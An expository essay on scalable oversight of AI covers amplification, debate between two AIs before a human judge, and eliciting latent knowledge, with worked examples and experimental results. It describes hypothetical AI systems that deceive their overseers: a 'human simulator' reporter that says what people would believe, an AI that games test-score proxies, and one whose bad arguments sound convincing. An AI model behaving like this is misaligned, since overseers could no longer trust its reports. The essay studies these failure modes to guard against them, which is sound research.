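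Amplification can make an AI trustworthy only if each piece of a task is small enough for a person to handle and large enough for them to see what it is for. Any computation can be broken down into additions and multiplications that a child could do, but people working on pieces that small would be like the man in Searle's Chinese room, who follows his instructions without knowing what the answer means. They could catch a mistake in arithmetic but not a bad plan.

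Experiments so far are consistent with this. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei used amplification to train neural networks on five simple problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. The networks learned nearly as efficiently as ones trained on the correct answers. But a short program stood in for the human, and the researchers already knew how to break each problem into smaller ones.

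OpenAI tried a more natural task in 2021. Its model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised the summaries until it had covered the whole book. The results matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5% of books. Many read like lists of events, and the process often lost the connections between them. The model was far weaker than today's, which may explain some of the loss.

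### Letting two AIs argue

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose a different method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who is right. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem, and each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

"AI safety via debate" uses complexity theory to show how far debate could extend a judge's reach. A judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can answer only the questions in the class P. If an AI offers a solution for the judge to check, the judge can settle the questions in NP. With a debate of polynomially many rounds, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

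One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice, one of the AIs, claims there are 82,026 primes between 1 and 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576). The true number is 82,025. The judge can't test a million numbers, but can ask Alice to split her claim in two. She says there are 43,390 in the lower half and 38,636 in the upper half. These have to add up to her total, which is wrong, so at least one of them must be wrong too.

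Bob, the other AI, knows that the upper half contains only 38,635 primes, so he challenges Alice's count for that half. Alice has to split it again, and Bob again picks a half where her count is wrong. After 20 rounds, only one number is left. Alice might, for example, be claiming that 1,000,001 is prime. Bob points out that it is 101 × 9,901, and the judge can check this with one multiplication. If Alice's total had been correct, she could have given correct counts in every round, and no challenge would have succeeded.

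The judge has followed one branch of a tree with more than a million leaves. A debate covering all numbers with up to 100 digits would take only about 333 rounds.

The same trick works for every problem in PSPACE. A computer with s bits of memory has at most 2<sup>s</sup> possible states, so if it ever answers, it does so within 2<sup>s</sup> steps. Alice claims that the answer is yes and states what the memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half of the run must differ from what she says, whatever halfway state she gives. Bob challenges that half, and they repeat the process on it. After s rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

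This result assumes optimal play, but Bob may need to do the whole exponential computation himself to know which half to challenge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) reduces the debaters' work to about T steps for problems where a procedure of T steps can check a proposed solution, and the judge's work grows with the logarithm of T. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any question an efficient debate can decide, the number of places in the debate the judge needs to look at grows only with the logarithm of the question's size.

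Real debaters may not be able to find the mistake, even if they suspect there is one. Suppose Alice gives an argument of 1,000 steps with one subtle flaw, and neither side knows where it is. Bob can only guess which step to challenge, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano called arguments like this "obfuscated arguments". In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a debate in which Bob can instead state how likely each step is to be true. Their guarantee holds only if small errors in these probabilities don't change the final answer much, and a long chain of delicate steps may not meet that condition.

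Experiments have had mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges gave the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. These judges lacked only facts, though, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed about 52% of the time when a system was 400 Elo points stronger than its overseers, and less often as the gap grew.

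### When the judge lacks the concept

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens when people can't see the facts that matter. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It learns to predict what a camera will show after any series of actions, then chooses actions that lead to a video people like. But a thief could steal the diamond and tape a photograph of it over the lens. To predict the video well, the AI would have to take account of the photograph, since that is why the picture never changes. Its activations would then contain the information that the diamond is gone, although people watching the video would think it was safe.

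We could train a second network, called a reporter, to read these activations and tell us whether the diamond is still there. For training, we would use cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on them:

- A *direct translator* tells us what the predictor's activations imply about the diamond.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and tells us that.

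The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when people are wrong. After the theft, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe, but nothing in the training favours either. We could add the photograph trick to the training cases, but the simulator might then learn what people who know about photographs would believe, and still be wrong about the next trick. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* adds that asking such an AI whether it is honest won't help, because it will say whatever we are most likely to believe.

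The human simulator may even be easier to learn. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, says the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The two may have different ontologies, meaning they divide the world into different kinds of things. If a chemist from 1770 asked a modern one whether the phlogiston had left a piece of burnt metal, a human simulator would say yes, as the earlier chemist would expect. An honest answer is harder because it has to explain that phlogiston doesn't exist and that the metal has gained oxygen. An AI whose concepts were as far ahead of ours might have the same trouble answering an ordinary question about a diamond.

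The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's activations, since a human simulator would tend to give the same answer whenever the video looked the same. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the activations as a source of randomness to choose among stories a person would find plausible, so its answers would vary as much as we liked without being any more truthful.

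Such a counterexample shows only that a training method could fail. If networks mostly share our concepts, as Wentworth conjectures, a direct translator may be easy to learn. Debate would also help with the photograph, because one AI could tell the judge to send a guard to check the lens.

Debate helps less when the answer depends on a concept that the judge doesn't have. Suppose two AIs disagree about whether some meat has spoiled, and one of them relies on a pattern in an electronic nose's readings that no human can grasp. However many times they split the question into smaller ones, they will end up arguing about what that pattern means, and the judge has no way to decide. The judge could try to learn the concept, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's. Otherwise, the judge can send a hundred samples to a laboratory and see how often each AI is right.

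### A game, a proof and a policy

People can check outcomes without understanding the reasoning more easily in some domains than in others. Games are the easiest, because anyone who can count the score knows who won. If a Go program wins 100 games out of 100, we can be about 95% confident that it would lose fewer than 3% of further games against similar opponents. That estimate doesn't cover different kinds of opponents. KataGo had an excellent record until someone trained a program specifically to beat it.

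A proof comes next, because the check is only useful if an expert understands what was proved. But a checked proof establishes much more than a record of wins can. A theorem about all even numbers covers infinitely many cases, and no future opponent can overturn it.

A social policy is by far the hardest of the three to check. Suppose an AI recommends a new way of teaching five-year-olds that should raise their incomes at the age of 40. The first result would take 35 years, and a hundred results, one after another, would take 3,500. A hundred countries could try the policy at once, but they differ in many other ways, and none could be compared with an otherwise identical country that didn't try it. People may also disagree about whether higher incomes were worth what the children gave up. Jaffe and Quinn's *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* remarks that other sciences have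 far less effective tools than mathematics for establishing what is reliable, and politics has weaker ones still.

A government would probably look at early signs, such as test scores after two years. These scores serve the same role as the camera in the vault. An AI that learned to recommend whatever raised them might find teaching methods that prepare children for the test but don't help them later in life.

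In policy, then, people depend much more on the AI's reasons. An official who can follow the argument may notice that the AI has assumed twice as many teachers as the country has. This gives some protection, though an AI can also make a bad argument sound convincing. The government could try the policy in a few towns first, or prefer policies it can reverse, but a two-year trial can't show what happens at age 40. If the AI had an excellent record on two-year forecasts but nobody could follow its reasons, the government would have to guess whether it would forecast as well over 35 years. It might reasonably choose a policy that looked slightly worse if its officials could examine the reasons for it.
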